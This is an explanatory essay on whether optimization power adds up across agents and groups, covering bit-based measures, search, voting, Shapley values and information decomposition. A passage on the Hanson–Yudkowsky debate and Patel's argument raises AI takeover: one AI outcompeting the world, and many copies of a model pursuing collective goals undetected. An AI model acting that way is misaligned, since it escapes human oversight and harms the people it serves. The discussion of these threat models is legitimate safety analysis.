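# Whether optimization power adds up across agents, subsystems and institutions

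## What is optimization power, and what would it mean for it to add up?

Optimization power is a proposed measure of how strongly a process steers the world toward outcomes that rank highly by some standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, introduced it in 2008 while trying to define intelligence in a way that wasn't specific to humans. It applies to anything that reliably hits a small target among the possible outcomes, including engineers, chess programs and natural selection. But many of the world's most impressive results came from groups, such as firms, laboratories and whole economies, and teams of AI programs have recently begun to produce such results too. Asking whether optimization power adds up means asking whether such a group has an amount of it that can be calculated from its members' amounts, and by what rule.

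### The measure

An optimizer, in this usage, is a process whose results are easier to predict from its goal than from its inner workings. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Someone playing against it can be fairly sure of losing without knowing which moves it will make. A coin that always lands heads is not an optimizer because, as Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) explains, talk of a goal would add nothing to the description "it always lands heads". The definition does not require an optimizer to have a mind or a single body.

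Measuring an optimizer's power requires a preference ordering and a baseline. The preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better. The optimizer doesn't have to hold it consciously, since an observer can infer it from behavior, but it must be consistent. Yudkowsky mentions gene variants in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Evolution can cycle through these variants forever without making progress, and he doesn't call that optimization. The baseline is the set of outcomes, with their probabilities, that one would expect if the optimizer did not act.

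The calculation itself is short. Take the outcome that the optimizer achieved, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high (including the achieved one), and find what share of the baseline they make up. Optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the baseline probability. Yudkowsky's simplest version counts outcomes, which treats them all as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, explicitly includes the default probabilities, so the share becomes the chance of doing this well by default.

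Suppose 1,024 flats are for rent and a tenant wants the cheapest. The baseline is a blind pick, with every flat equally likely. Each bit of the score is one halving of the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If the tenant gets the cheapest flat, only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, and the score is 10 bits because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1. The second-cheapest flat scores 9 bits, the eighth-cheapest 7, the 512th 1, and the most expensive zero. Where the result of an action is uncertain, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the bits over the possible results, so a coin toss between the cheapest flat and the 512th scores 5.5 bits.

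The scale is logarithmic, so adding two optimizers' bits means multiplying the rarities of their results. A 20-bit result is about one in a million, a target 1,024 times smaller than a 10-bit result.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems, and he offers it as an ideal for judging rougher methods. The figure also ignores the resources used. One reader of *Optimization* objected that if time and number of attempts don't count, the "best" method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing optimization power from intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimization, and the essay suggests dividing the bits by the resources used to measure intelligence. He soon admitted, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), that this division was handwaving. A mind that gets 80 bits from two trillion computing steps may be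 far better designed than one that gets 40 bits from one trillion, though the ratio is the same. The omission of resources is hard to overlook when measuring groups, because a group nearly always has more hours and money available than any of its members.

### Why two scores may not share a unit

The tenant's 10 bits depend on ranking flats by rent. If the flats were ranked by floor area instead, the same flat might come 700th, and leasing it would count as only about half a bit.

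They depend just as much on the baseline. Suppose the listings appear in order of rent, cheapest first, and half of all careless visitors take whatever is at the top. The chance of getting the cheapest flat without trying is now one in two, so the tenant has achieved only 1 bit. Suppose instead that the original listings also include 1,024 garages, each worse than any flat and as likely as a flat to be picked at random. The tenant's score rises to 11 bits, although the search and the home are the same. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the point with tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The baseline can include that difference, but the commenter argued that choosing the baseline is then most of the problem.

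Yudkowsky recognizes some of this in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He notes that people judge a solution against a baseline that already includes human intelligence, so they give little credit for an answer that any adult would find obvious but no chimpanzee would ever reach. He adds that Deep Blue's programmers can regard it as a single piece of work, done once, while the program has to optimize every game afresh. A total that credits both the programmers and the program with the wins counts some bits of optimization twice.

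A similar difficulty came up in the comments on *Optimization*. One reader pointed out that how good a car someone can build depends heavily on the surrounding society. Alone on a desert island, the reader could have built only a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he wrote of "optimization processes" and not just optimizers. He said a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science." He thus credited the bits to something much larger than the engineer, but he gave no way to divide them among the contributors.

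Suppose a second tenant wants space and finds the largest flat in the city, which also scores 10 bits. Yudkowsky counts it as an advantage of the measure that it helps to compare minds with different preferences. Up to a point it does, since both tenants hit a target that a blind pick would hit one time in 1,024. But being able to compare two scores doesn't mean they can be added. Two athletes can each be the best in a thousand at their own sport even if there is no sport at which they are jointly the best in a million. A combined score of 20 bits would need a ranking of the combined outcomes, which neither tenant's ranking provides.

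Utility-based measures have not yet supplied a common unit for optimization, so anyone who wants to add scores across optimizers has to choose a shared ranking and a shared baseline first, and defend the choice. A plain ranking records that one outcome beats another, but not by how much. A utility function keeps that information by giving each outcome a number, but its zero point and scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a sound measure should not change when they do. John Wentworth's approach ties bits directly to utility, so doubling the utility scale doubles the bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every outcome from the worst one up, and finds that adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low. The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), states the desirable properties formally and shows that no measure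 can have all of them.

### Three things that "adding up" can mean

Even with those choices made, someone who says that a group's abilities add up may mean any of three things.

The most literal claim is that the members' bits sum, so two people who achieve 10 bits each alone achieve 20 as a pair. Optimization power is then additive. It is subadditive if the whole achieves less than the sum of what the parts achieve alone, and superadditive if it achieves more. For example, two neighbors might each pick the best of 1,024 possible planting plans for a garden, where neither garden affects the other. There are about a million combined results, and the pair has reached the best one, so it scores 20 bits. The bits sum even though the neighbors are not working toward a common goal. If one garden died, the other neighbor would carry on as before, and only an onlooker ranks the two gardens as a set.

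A weaker claim is that the group outperforms its best member. Suppose two friends take a pub quiz of ten true-or-false questions, and each would get eight right alone. Of the 1,024 possible answer sheets, 56 have at least eight right answers, so each friend's score is worth about 4.2 bits relative to blind guessing. Together they catch one of their mistakes and get nine right. Only 11 sheets do at least that well, so their joint score is worth about 6.5 bits, which is more than either friend's score but well below the 8.4 bits that their separate scores add up to. If they had got all ten right, they would have scored 10 bits, which is more than the sum. With a third friend of the same standard, the separate scores would add up to 12.6 bits, which the group could not reach because no answer sheet is worth more than 10.

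The remaining claim is that a group steers toward one goal, meaning that its joint behavior moves things up a single ranking and keeps doing so when something gets in the way. A family walking to a mountain hut does this if they find a way around a fallen tree and carry on. But they walk at the pace of the youngest child, and reach the hut at four o'clock when the eldest could have been there by two. If arriving earlier is better, the family does worse than its best member would alone, even though its direction is clear.

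Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. A company almost certainly designs better aircraft than its best engineer could alone, but this does not show that ten thousand employees have ten thousand times one employee's power, or that the company has any particular goal.

### The debate behind the question

The question took its present form in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* over whether a single AI, by improving its own design, could go from insignificance to mastery of the world in a very short time. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky wrote early on that Hanson was looking at populations and the use of resources, while he himself was looking at "production of improbable patterns."

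Hanson explained his view most clearly in an exchange with Yudkowsky on December 10, 2008, where he put the growth that Yudkowsky's scenario required at more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought that was too much for a week. He guessed that it would take some years of work to reach a critical point, and that the AI would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and by more afterward. Hanson explained that he meant growth in "total capacity to do things, something like economic product." He reasoned that humanity is about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one human, so an AI able to take over the world must be roughly that much bigger than one human too, and it would presumably start out much smaller than one.

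That step sums over people, treating the world as something like ten billion times one person. This is reasonable for economic output, because prices put bread and software into one currency. Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of accounting in October, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. He argued that the prices come from the economy whose ability is in question, and that a more capable system might value the same resources quite differently. Accepting market prices therefore leaves no way to ask "How smart is a human economy?" Hanson had suggested describing a system by its production function, which gives its output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. Yudkowsky replied by challenging economists to show how that would work for minds whose goals one does not know in advance.

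Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the importance of farming. Hanson counted it among the great jumps in human capacity, after the arrival of humans and before industry. Yudkowsky said it had not occurred to him as a major innovation. In his view, farming produced in some places a hundred times as many people, but they were badly fed and each perhaps optimized slightly worse than before. He granted that adding people can sometimes yield more optimization, but he thought farming mattered more because its surpluses led to cities, specialized work and writing.

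Hanson writes in *Foom Debate, Again* that most global processes of biological or economic growth can be thought of as optimization processes, and that research on economic growth is the best place to learn how broad capacities increase. In a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he described the contest as a machine in a basement "outcompeting the entire rest of the world." For that comparison to favor the world, people's abilities have to add up in more than one sense. Their combined output has to be vast, and enough of it has to help them compete with the machine. With the same total product, an economy in which nearly everyone goes on baking bread and selling insurance would resist the machine much less than one in which people had noticed the danger.

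Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that political leaders owe their power to the many people who cooperate with them, and very little to what their own brains could do in isolation. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, rather than one AI to outthink the world. Such firms would run on AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps using tools, often alongside copies of themselves. If no firm's systems came out on top, the result would be a multipolar scenario, in which there are several powerful AI systems and none dominates the others. Some people find this reassuring because they expect rivals to check each other, and others say that large corporations are already superintelligences and the world has lived with them. Both arguments assume something about how the abilities of many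 agents combine. One reader's objection to Patel does too: thousands of near-identical copies of a very capable model could pursue collective goals in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. The copies would have to work together to do this, and the later ones would have to contribute something that the earlier ones had not.

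## When do the efforts of several searchers sum?

Many people looking for the same thing in the same way add little to what one of them would find alone. Suppose someone tries about a million (2²⁰) options at random and keeps the best. Roughly one option in a million is that good, so it scores about 20 bits. If 1,024 people do this independently and keep only the best option any of them finds, they try about a billion (2³⁰) options in total. The best one scores about 30 bits, although their separate scores add up to more than 20,000.

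In general, n equally good searchers get log₂ n bits more than one alone. Each doubling of the team adds one bit, so raising a score from 20 bits to 40 would take about a million searchers. The extra bits may also add little value. One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) imagined a problem in which half of all solutions have at least 99% of the highest possible value. One bit is enough to get such a solution, and a hundred more would barely improve it.

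The figure depends slightly on what "a million random tries" means, which the post leaves open. The best of 2²⁰ draws from a very long list scores 20.8 bits on average, because some lucky finds are much rarer than one in a million. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) studies the same procedure in language models, where a program generates n answers and keeps the one that scores best. A standard formula for how far this shifts the model's output is log(n) − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. For n = 2²⁰ that comes to 18.6 bits. The two figures measure different things, but multiplying the number of tries by 1,024 adds 10 bits to either.

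The formula is accurate while n is small compared with the number of possible answers. Beyond that, the shift it predicts keeps rising, but the real shift levels off. Similarly, no number of tenants can score more than 10 bits on a list of 1,024 flats. If 1,024 tenants each view one flat at random, there is a 63% chance that somebody sees the cheapest, and the best find averages about 9.5 bits. If they divide up the list so that each views a different flat, they are guaranteed all 10 bits, so good organization adds about half a bit in this kind of search.

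### Problems that come in parts

If each of the 1,024 people instead works on a separate part of a problem, they still try a billion options in total. But every 20-bit find contributes to the result, which could reach 20,480 bits.

Dividing a search among several people works only if they can judge a part without having the rest. For example, suppose a lock has two wheels with 1,024 positions each. Opening it counts as 20 bits of optimization, because only one combination in about a million works. If each wheel clicks in the right position, two people can take a wheel each and finish within 1,024 tries apiece. If nothing happens until both wheels are right, they may have to try all million or so combinations.

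Even when people can judge the parts separately, the bits need not sum exactly. Take two dials that run from 1 to 8, where higher is better and every setting is equally likely by default. Both stand at 7. Two of a dial's eight settings are at least that good, so each dial scores 2 bits by itself. For the pair there are 64 possible settings, and its score depends on how one ranks them:

| What makes a pair good | Settings at least as good | Score of the pair |
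|---|---|---|
| The lower dial | 4 of 64 | 4 bits |
| The total of both dials | 6 of 64 | 3.4 bits |
| The higher dial | 28 of 64 | 1.2 bits |

Ranking by the total counts two extra settings, 6 with 8 and 8 with 6, because one dial can make up for the other. More dials allow more of these combinations. Ten dials at 7 score 20 bits in all when ranked separately, but only 12.5 when ranked by their total. Similarly, when a company is judged by its overall profit, a good year in one division can make up for a bad year in another, so adding up the divisions' bits overstates what the company has achieved.

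In cases like this, the sum of the parts' scores can't be lower than the whole's score, provided that improving one part never makes the whole worse and that the parts are independent by default. Every setting with both dials at 7 or above is then at least as good as the actual one, and these settings make up a quarter of a quarter, or one-sixteenth, of the possibilities. If other settings are also at least as good, the whole's score can only be lower. The whole can exceed the sum only if one of the two conditions fails. For example, if two departments share a budget, one may normally do well only when the other does badly. A year in which both do well is then rarer than their separate records suggest, so the organization scores more bits than the two departments' scores added together.

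A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sketched a formula for the difference between the separate and the joint scores:

gap = log₂ [ P(pair at least as good) / (P(first at least as good) × P(second at least as good)) ]

For the dials ranked by total, the gap is log₂((6/64) / (1/16)), or about 0.6 bits, the difference between 4 and 3.4. The commenter's version averages the gap over all outcomes, by analogy with mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The formula doesn't divide the gap among the contributors. Methods such as Shapley values and information decompositions are designed for that.

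### Building on earlier finds

People who share a single target can gain far more than the log₂ n extra bits they would get by searching in parallel if they take turns. Suppose the first searcher tries 1,024 options and finds one in the top 1,024th. The second can then draw new options only from those at least as good. After another 1,024 tries, the second finds one in the top 1,024th of the top 1,024th. The fractions multiply, so the bits add, for a total of about 20. Searching in parallel, the two would have got 11. Ten people taking turns would get 100 bits, compared with about 13 in parallel.

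Nearly all of this advantage comes from assuming that the second searcher can avoid worse options. That is roughly true where small changes to a good thing are often good too, as with a recipe. It's false for a combination lock that gives no feedback, since a combination one digit off is no more useful than any other. Most real problems probably lie in between. If only one change in 32 keeps the quality already reached, 1,024 tries include 32 useful ones, and each turn adds 5 bits instead of 10.

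A relay can also get stuck on a poor solution. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared a landscape with a single hill to one with many, where a searcher who only walks uphill may end up on a low summit. Yudkowsky replied that the measure leaves out the landscape's shape by design, because the shape depends on who is searching. Solutions that are close together for a human designer may be far apart for natural selection, which has to get from one to the other by changing DNA. This is a reason to expect a mixed team to get further than a relay of identical searchers, since a step that is out of reach for one member may be easy for another.

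*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that ranks alone give no justified way to sum the steps of a relay, though they can pick out something like the best, worst or middle step. Numbering the states from the bottom up would allow a sum, but the essay calls that a hack. Bits can be summed as long as the baseline moves with each step. The second searcher's 10 bits are measured against the options at least as good as the first searcher's find. The final result is worth 20 bits measured from the original baseline, but giving all 20 to the second searcher while the first keeps 10 would count the first 10 twice.

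### When searchers want opposite things

Optimization power is a poor measure of how hard two opponents are trying. In a tug-of-war, the better the rope's position is for one team, the worse it is for the other. If the rope ends up in the middle of its range, half the possible positions are at least as good as this one for the left-hand team, and half are for the right-hand team. Each team scores 1 bit, whether they are toddlers or weightlifters.

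Adding their scores makes things worse. If one team achieves a result in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes by its own ranking, it scores 10 bits and its opponents score almost nothing, so the total is about 10. If the result is a tie, the total is 2 bits, the lowest possible. As a measure of effort, the total would therefore imply that the most evenly matched contests involved the least effort.

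In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant accepted that a simple algorithm could have immense optimization power when left alone, but said its power would drop close to zero if competent agents tried to stop it. On this view, the score describes a system in its surroundings, so the scores that two rivals earn separately don't predict what either will achieve against the other. Another participant suggested putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which is left at the end. That would rank them by strength but wouldn't give quantities to add. The bits also leave out the resources that opponents use up in such contests.

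### Votes and correlated judgments

A group can also pool its members' judgments by voting. The classic result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one-half, a majority of three or more voters is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one-half, the majority is right less often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches zero as the group grows. With p at 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101.

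If two answers are equally likely by default, choosing the right one counts as 1 bit of optimization, however many people vote for it. A larger group just chooses it more reliably. But the evidence from their votes does sum. An independent vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds in favor of an answer by 1.5, and a vote the other way divides them by 1.5. A 7–4 split leaves a net three votes, so odds that started out even become 1.5³ to 1, or about 3.4 to 1.

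Real voters read the same newspapers and make some of the same mistakes. The usual correction comes from averaging numerical estimates. If N independent estimates have the same variance (the average squared error, if they are right on average), the variance of their mean is N times smaller than that of one estimate. If every two estimates have the same correlation, the variance shrinks less, and the mean is only as accurate as one taken over a smaller number of independent estimates. That number is the effective team size:

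effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

Thirty people whose judgments are correlated at 0.5 have an effective size of 30 / 15.5, or about two independent people. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, thirty people are worth about eight and a thousand are worth just under ten. The formula also matters for teams of AI models, since copies of one model tend to share its errors.

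For majority votes the formula is only a rough guide, because the result depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose 31 voters, each right 60% of the time, copy a single member on half of all questions and vote independently on the rest. Their correlation is 0.5 and their effective size is again about two, yet the majority is right about 74% of the time, compared with 60% for two independent voters who settle ties by tossing a coin.

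### Additivity as a requirement on the measure

Gains in expected utility are an obvious candidate for a measure that sums more often than bits do. If a dial's utility is the number it shows, a random setting averages 4.5, so moving it to 7 gains 2.5. If the utility of a pair of dials is the total of their numbers, moving both to 7 gains 5. John Wentworth's measure, which ties bits to utility, sums in the same way. But both measures depend on utility's arbitrary scale.

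Alex Altair tried to avoid this in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). Altair wanted a constant amount of optimization power to produce exponential growth in expected utility, and tentatively proposed dividing the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute size. The result doesn't depend on the scale of utility, but it does depend on where zero lies. Like interest rates, these values don't add up: two savings accounts that each grow by 5% a year grow by 5% together, not 10%. One commenter preferred the plain rate of change, which does sum, as interest in dollars does across accounts.

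*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) illustrates this difference between rates and amounts. It takes additivity across non-interacting activities as an axiom, and earlier versions also claimed that the sum of several agents' growth rates could not exceed a limit set by their joint information. External reviewers found a counterexample, which coin tosses can illustrate. Two gamblers who both know each result in advance and bet at even odds each double their money every round. Their growth rates are one bit each and sum to two, though a coin toss carries only one bit of information. If they pool their money, the pool also only doubles each round. The corrected limit applies to a group that pools both its money and its information, where a second agent who knows only what the first knows adds nothing to the growth rate. As Qian acknowledges, the corrected result follows directly from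 established betting theory, so it doesn't depend on the paper's more ambitious claims about value.

Another approach treats optimization power as an input. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer by four properties. With zero power, it changes nothing. More power never lowers the expected value of its target. As power grows without limit, probability concentrates on outcomes where the target is near its maximum, and the target's expected value approaches that maximum. The definition doesn't require power to be additive. One optimizer that meets it jumps straight to the best outcome with any power above zero, so extra power has no effect.

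In the other example, the Boltzmann optimizer, power does add up. The optimizer multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(k × value), where k is its power, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a good outcome has value 1, a bad one has value 0, and both are equally likely at first. An optimizer with k = 1.1 raises the odds of the good outcome to about 3 to 1. A second optimizer with the same power and goal then raises them to about 9 to 1, as a single optimizer with k = 2.2 would. If the second favors the bad outcome instead, the odds return to even. Measured in bits, the expected score is 0.5 with no optimizer, 0.75 with one and 0.9 with two. The second optimizer adds fewer bits than the first, so their combined effort is additive in k but subadditive in bits.

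In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) explicitly require additivity, but for a different quantity, a person's power. They measure it by how many possible goals the person could attain, and how reliably. Suppose someone can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals at work and any one of four at home. They have 3 bits of power at work and 2 at home. If work and home don't affect each other, they can attain any of 32 combinations, which is 5 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that their other axioms for individual power require a particular sum over goals, and that additivity then requires taking the logarithm of that sum.

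The axiom covers only settings that don't interact and goals of the form "this at work and that at home," which excludes a goal such as "a total of at least 14 on the two dials." Even where power adds across the separate parts of one person's life, Heitzig and Potham don't add it across people. They want an AI system to care most about those with little power, so their formula gives less weight to the strong. With its inequality setting at 1, two people with 10 bits each have a combined power of 9 bits, and raising one of them to 20 bits brings it to just under 10.

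The published lists of desirable properties for optimization measures mostly leave out additivity. Neither Altair's criteria nor the six formal requirements in the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* include it. The six require a measure to vary continuously, not depend on the scale of utility, not depend on its zero point, give zero when expected utility stays the same, rise whenever expected utility rises, and score a random mixture of two actions as the average of their scores. The sequel proves that any measure meeting all six is expected utility in some choice of units, and so fails a seventh, informal requirement that it be interesting. This doesn't rule out an additive measure, since expected utility itself sums in the dial example.

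Yudkowsky's measure breaks three of the six rules. It isn't continuous, it can fall when expected utility rises, and it doesn't assign zero to doing nothing. A random pick from a long list scores 1.4 bits on average, so the scores of a thousand people who choose at random add up to about 1,400 bits. Scott Garrabrant's alternative breaks only the rule about mixtures. It scores an optimizer by the smallest shift in probabilities that would have done at least as well, so leaving the probabilities unchanged scores zero.

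When Claude Shannon derived the measure of information in bits, he required the information in two independent events to equal the sum of the information in each. The sequel suggests a similar requirement for optimization but leaves the details open. In one version it mentions, the score for going from a first set of probabilities to a third should equal the score for going from the first to the second plus the score for going from the second to the third. The Boltzmann optimizer's k already satisfies this when both steps aim at the same target.

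## How can overlapping and interdependent contributions be told apart?

Effective team size corrects for members who repeat each other, but some contributions are also interdependent. The two halves of a torn map, for example, are of little use until someone combines them. Overlap makes the whole less than the sum of its parts and interdependence makes it more, so the two effects can cancel out and be missed when only the totals are compared.

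### Splitting what two sources reveal

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a lamp is as likely to be on as off, someone who can't see it faces 1 bit of uncertainty. A friend who can see it and always tells the truth removes the whole bit. A friend who is right 90% of the time removes about half of it, and one who guesses removes none. Unlike bits of optimization, these bits don't depend on how good the outcome is.

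Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to split up the information that two sources, A and B, provide about an outcome. Redundancy is the part that either source would provide alone. Unique information is the part that one source has and the other lacks. Synergy is the part that appears only when the sources are combined. The method is known as partial information decomposition, and its parts have to fit three totals:

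A and B together = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

A alone = redundancy + unique to A

B alone = redundancy + unique to B

If two friends can both see the lamp, each provides 1 bit alone, and together they still provide only 1 bit, all of it redundant.

Now suppose the lamp hangs over a staircase with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. It is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they match, a rule known as exclusive-or. One friend can see only the top switch, and the other only the bottom one. If all four combinations of positions are equally likely, knowing one switch's position doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the lamp, but knowing both removes it. The friends provide 1 bit together and nothing individually, so the whole bit is synergy.

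Suppose the friends watching the switches also both know whether a party is on Friday or Saturday. Each friend alone provides 1 bit about the combination of day and lamp, and together they provide 2 bits. The totals add up even though both friends provide the same bit about the day and the bit about the lamp requires them both. Subtracting the two separate totals from the joint one always gives synergy minus redundancy, so equal amounts cancel out. An older measure, interaction information, mixes the two in this way, which is Williams and Beer's explanation for why it is sometimes negative.

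### Removing one member at a time

A natural way to judge a contribution is to take it away and see what is lost. This misleads in both lamp examples:

| | Both friends see the lamp | Each friend sees one switch |
|---|---|---|
| Both friends together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Either friend alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Lost if one friend leaves | 0 bits | 1 bit |

When both friends see the lamp, either can leave without any loss, so the test gives both a contribution of zero. When each sees one switch, either departure loses the whole bit, so the two losses add up to 2 bits although the pair had only 1. In general, a member's departure loses that member's unique information plus the synergy. Adding up these losses therefore leaves out redundancy and counts synergy twice. Adding up what each member achieves alone counts redundancy twice and leaves out synergy.

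The same thing happens with the data used to train AI models. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes two copyright owners with nearly identical data. Removing either owner's data barely changes the model, so both score close to zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that in a simplified dataset where every kind of example appears at least twice, each example scores exactly zero.

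### Sharing out the credit

The economist Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide credit that avoids these totals. A member's Shapley value is what they add when they join the group, averaged over all the orders in which members could join one at a time.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrates the Shapley value with a market for gloves. In the smallest interesting case, two people each own a right-hand glove and a third owns a left-hand glove. A pair is worth $1 and an odd glove is worth nothing. The three people can arrive in six orders. The owner of the left glove completes a pair in the four orders where someone else comes first, and so gets 4/6 of a dollar, or about 67 cents. Each owner of a right glove completes a pair only in the one order where the left glove's owner comes first and they come second, and so gets 1/6 of a dollar, or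 about 17 cents.

The shares add up to $1 because of how they are calculated, which doesn't show that the contributions themselves add up. In every order of joining, the amounts the members add sum to the group's total, so the averages of those amounts do too. Each friend's Shapley value is half a bit in both lamp examples, even though the friends duplicate each other in one and depend on each other in the other. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes the value as a good answer to the normative question of who should be paid what. The calculation also needs a figure for what every possible subgroup could achieve, on a scale that all the members share, and a group of ten has 1,023 subgroups.

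Researchers have started to use Shapley values for teams of language models. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) recommends them for rewarding AI agents, partly on the grounds that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing. But *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that someone who copies a dataset gets as large a share as its creator. Which result holds depends on how useful the copy would be without the original. If it would be just as useful, the copier and the creator split the credit equally. If the copier would have had nothing to offer, the copier gets nothing.

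### The dispute over redundancy

Partial information decomposition has four unknown parts but only three totals to calculate them from. In the two lamp examples this doesn't matter, because only one answer fits the totals without making any part negative. In other cases, researchers have to define one of the parts, and most start with redundancy.

Williams and Beer define redundancy as the average, over possible outcomes, of the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each outcome. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this doesn't fully capture redundancy. Two sources can give the same amount of information about an outcome without giving the same information. The standard counterexample is a toss of two coins, where the outcome is the pair of results. Each coin narrows four possibilities down to two, so each gives 1 bit about every outcome.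 By this definition, the coins have 1 bit of redundancy, and 1 bit of synergy to make the totals fit, even though neither coin reveals anything about the other.

The 2012 paper's remedy became known as the identity axiom. It requires that when the outcome consists of just the two sources, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them. For two independently tossed coins, both are zero.

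Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that this sensible rule conflicts with four others once there are three sources: the order of the sources doesn't matter, a single source's redundancy with itself is all its information, adding a source never increases redundancy, and no part is negative.

The staircase shows why. Suppose three people watch the top switch, the bottom switch and the lamp, and the outcome is the state of all three. Any two of these determine the third, so the outcome contains only 2 bits. By the identity axiom, no two watchers overlap. But each watcher's bit is also available from the other two combined, which makes three separate overlaps of 1 bit each. These overlaps total 3 bits, more than the outcome contains, so some other part has to be negative.

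*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on which is best. It reports that only six of the 19 measures are additive, meaning that the redundancy in two unrelated systems taken together is the sum of the redundancy in each. Williams and Beer's measure is not one of the six. *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) avoids the conflict by leaving redundancy out. It uses a version of the Shapley value to give each combination of sources a fair share of the information, so a copied bit appears as half a bit for each source. This keeps every part non-negative, but the decomposition no longer shows that the sources overlap.

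### Too many parts and too little data

Even with an agreed definition, large groups would be hard to analyze because the number of parts grows rapidly with the number of sources. Two sources produce four parts, three produce 18 and five produce 7,579. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, consider the full calculation intractable for six or more sources. Researchers can look at pairs or triplets instead, but they will miss any synergy that requires more members.

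Small samples also make unrelated things look connected. Two people who each toss a coin ten times will probably see some chance pattern between their results. Mutual information can't be negative, so such accidents never cancel out, and estimates from limited data are too high on average. A standard approximation for two unrelated quantities, with a and b possible values and n observations, is:

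false information = (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2n × ln 2) bits

With 20 observations of two yes-or-no quantities, the false information is only 0.04 bits. It rises to about 0.3 bits if a researcher measures how well two agents' current moves predict their next ones, sorting every move into "high" or "low." The two agents then have four possible combinations of current moves and four of next moves.

### A guessing game for language models

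Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In every round of a game, each agent guesses a whole number, and the ten guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot, so the agents do better if they react differently.

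Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the rules. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, with details such as an occupation and personality traits. The third combined personas with an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One test measured how well the group's error in one round predicted its error in a later round, then subtracted how well each agent's guess predicted that later error on its own. A positive score means that the group's error carries information that the individual guesses do not. A negative score doesn't rule out synergy, because information shared by several agents is subtracted once for each of them. If ten agents moved in lockstep and their total alternated between too high and too low, the group's error would predict the next one perfectly, providing 1 bit of information. Each agent's guess would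 provide the same bit, so the score would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

Only about 3.5% of the groups passed this test individually at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups. Their combined result was highly significant, and the typical score, corrected for small samples, was above zero with all three prompts.

Another test used partial information decomposition to measure how well two agents' current guesses predicted their next pair of guesses. It also found synergy with every prompt, but it relied on Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy, so the two-coin problem applies directly. If two agents ignored each other and each kept repeating its own last guess, high or low, the definition would give 1 bit of synergy. As a check, Riedl tried a different definition that tends to overestimate redundancy, on the grounds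 that this makes the synergy estimates more conservative. But with the totals fixed, every extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy, so this definition tends to overestimate synergy too.

Measured synergy therefore has to be compared with synergy in shuffled data. In one such comparison, Riedl shifted the agents' records in time relative to each other, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks any coordination between them. Synergy that remains after the shift can't come from coordination, so only synergy above that level counts as evidence of coordination.

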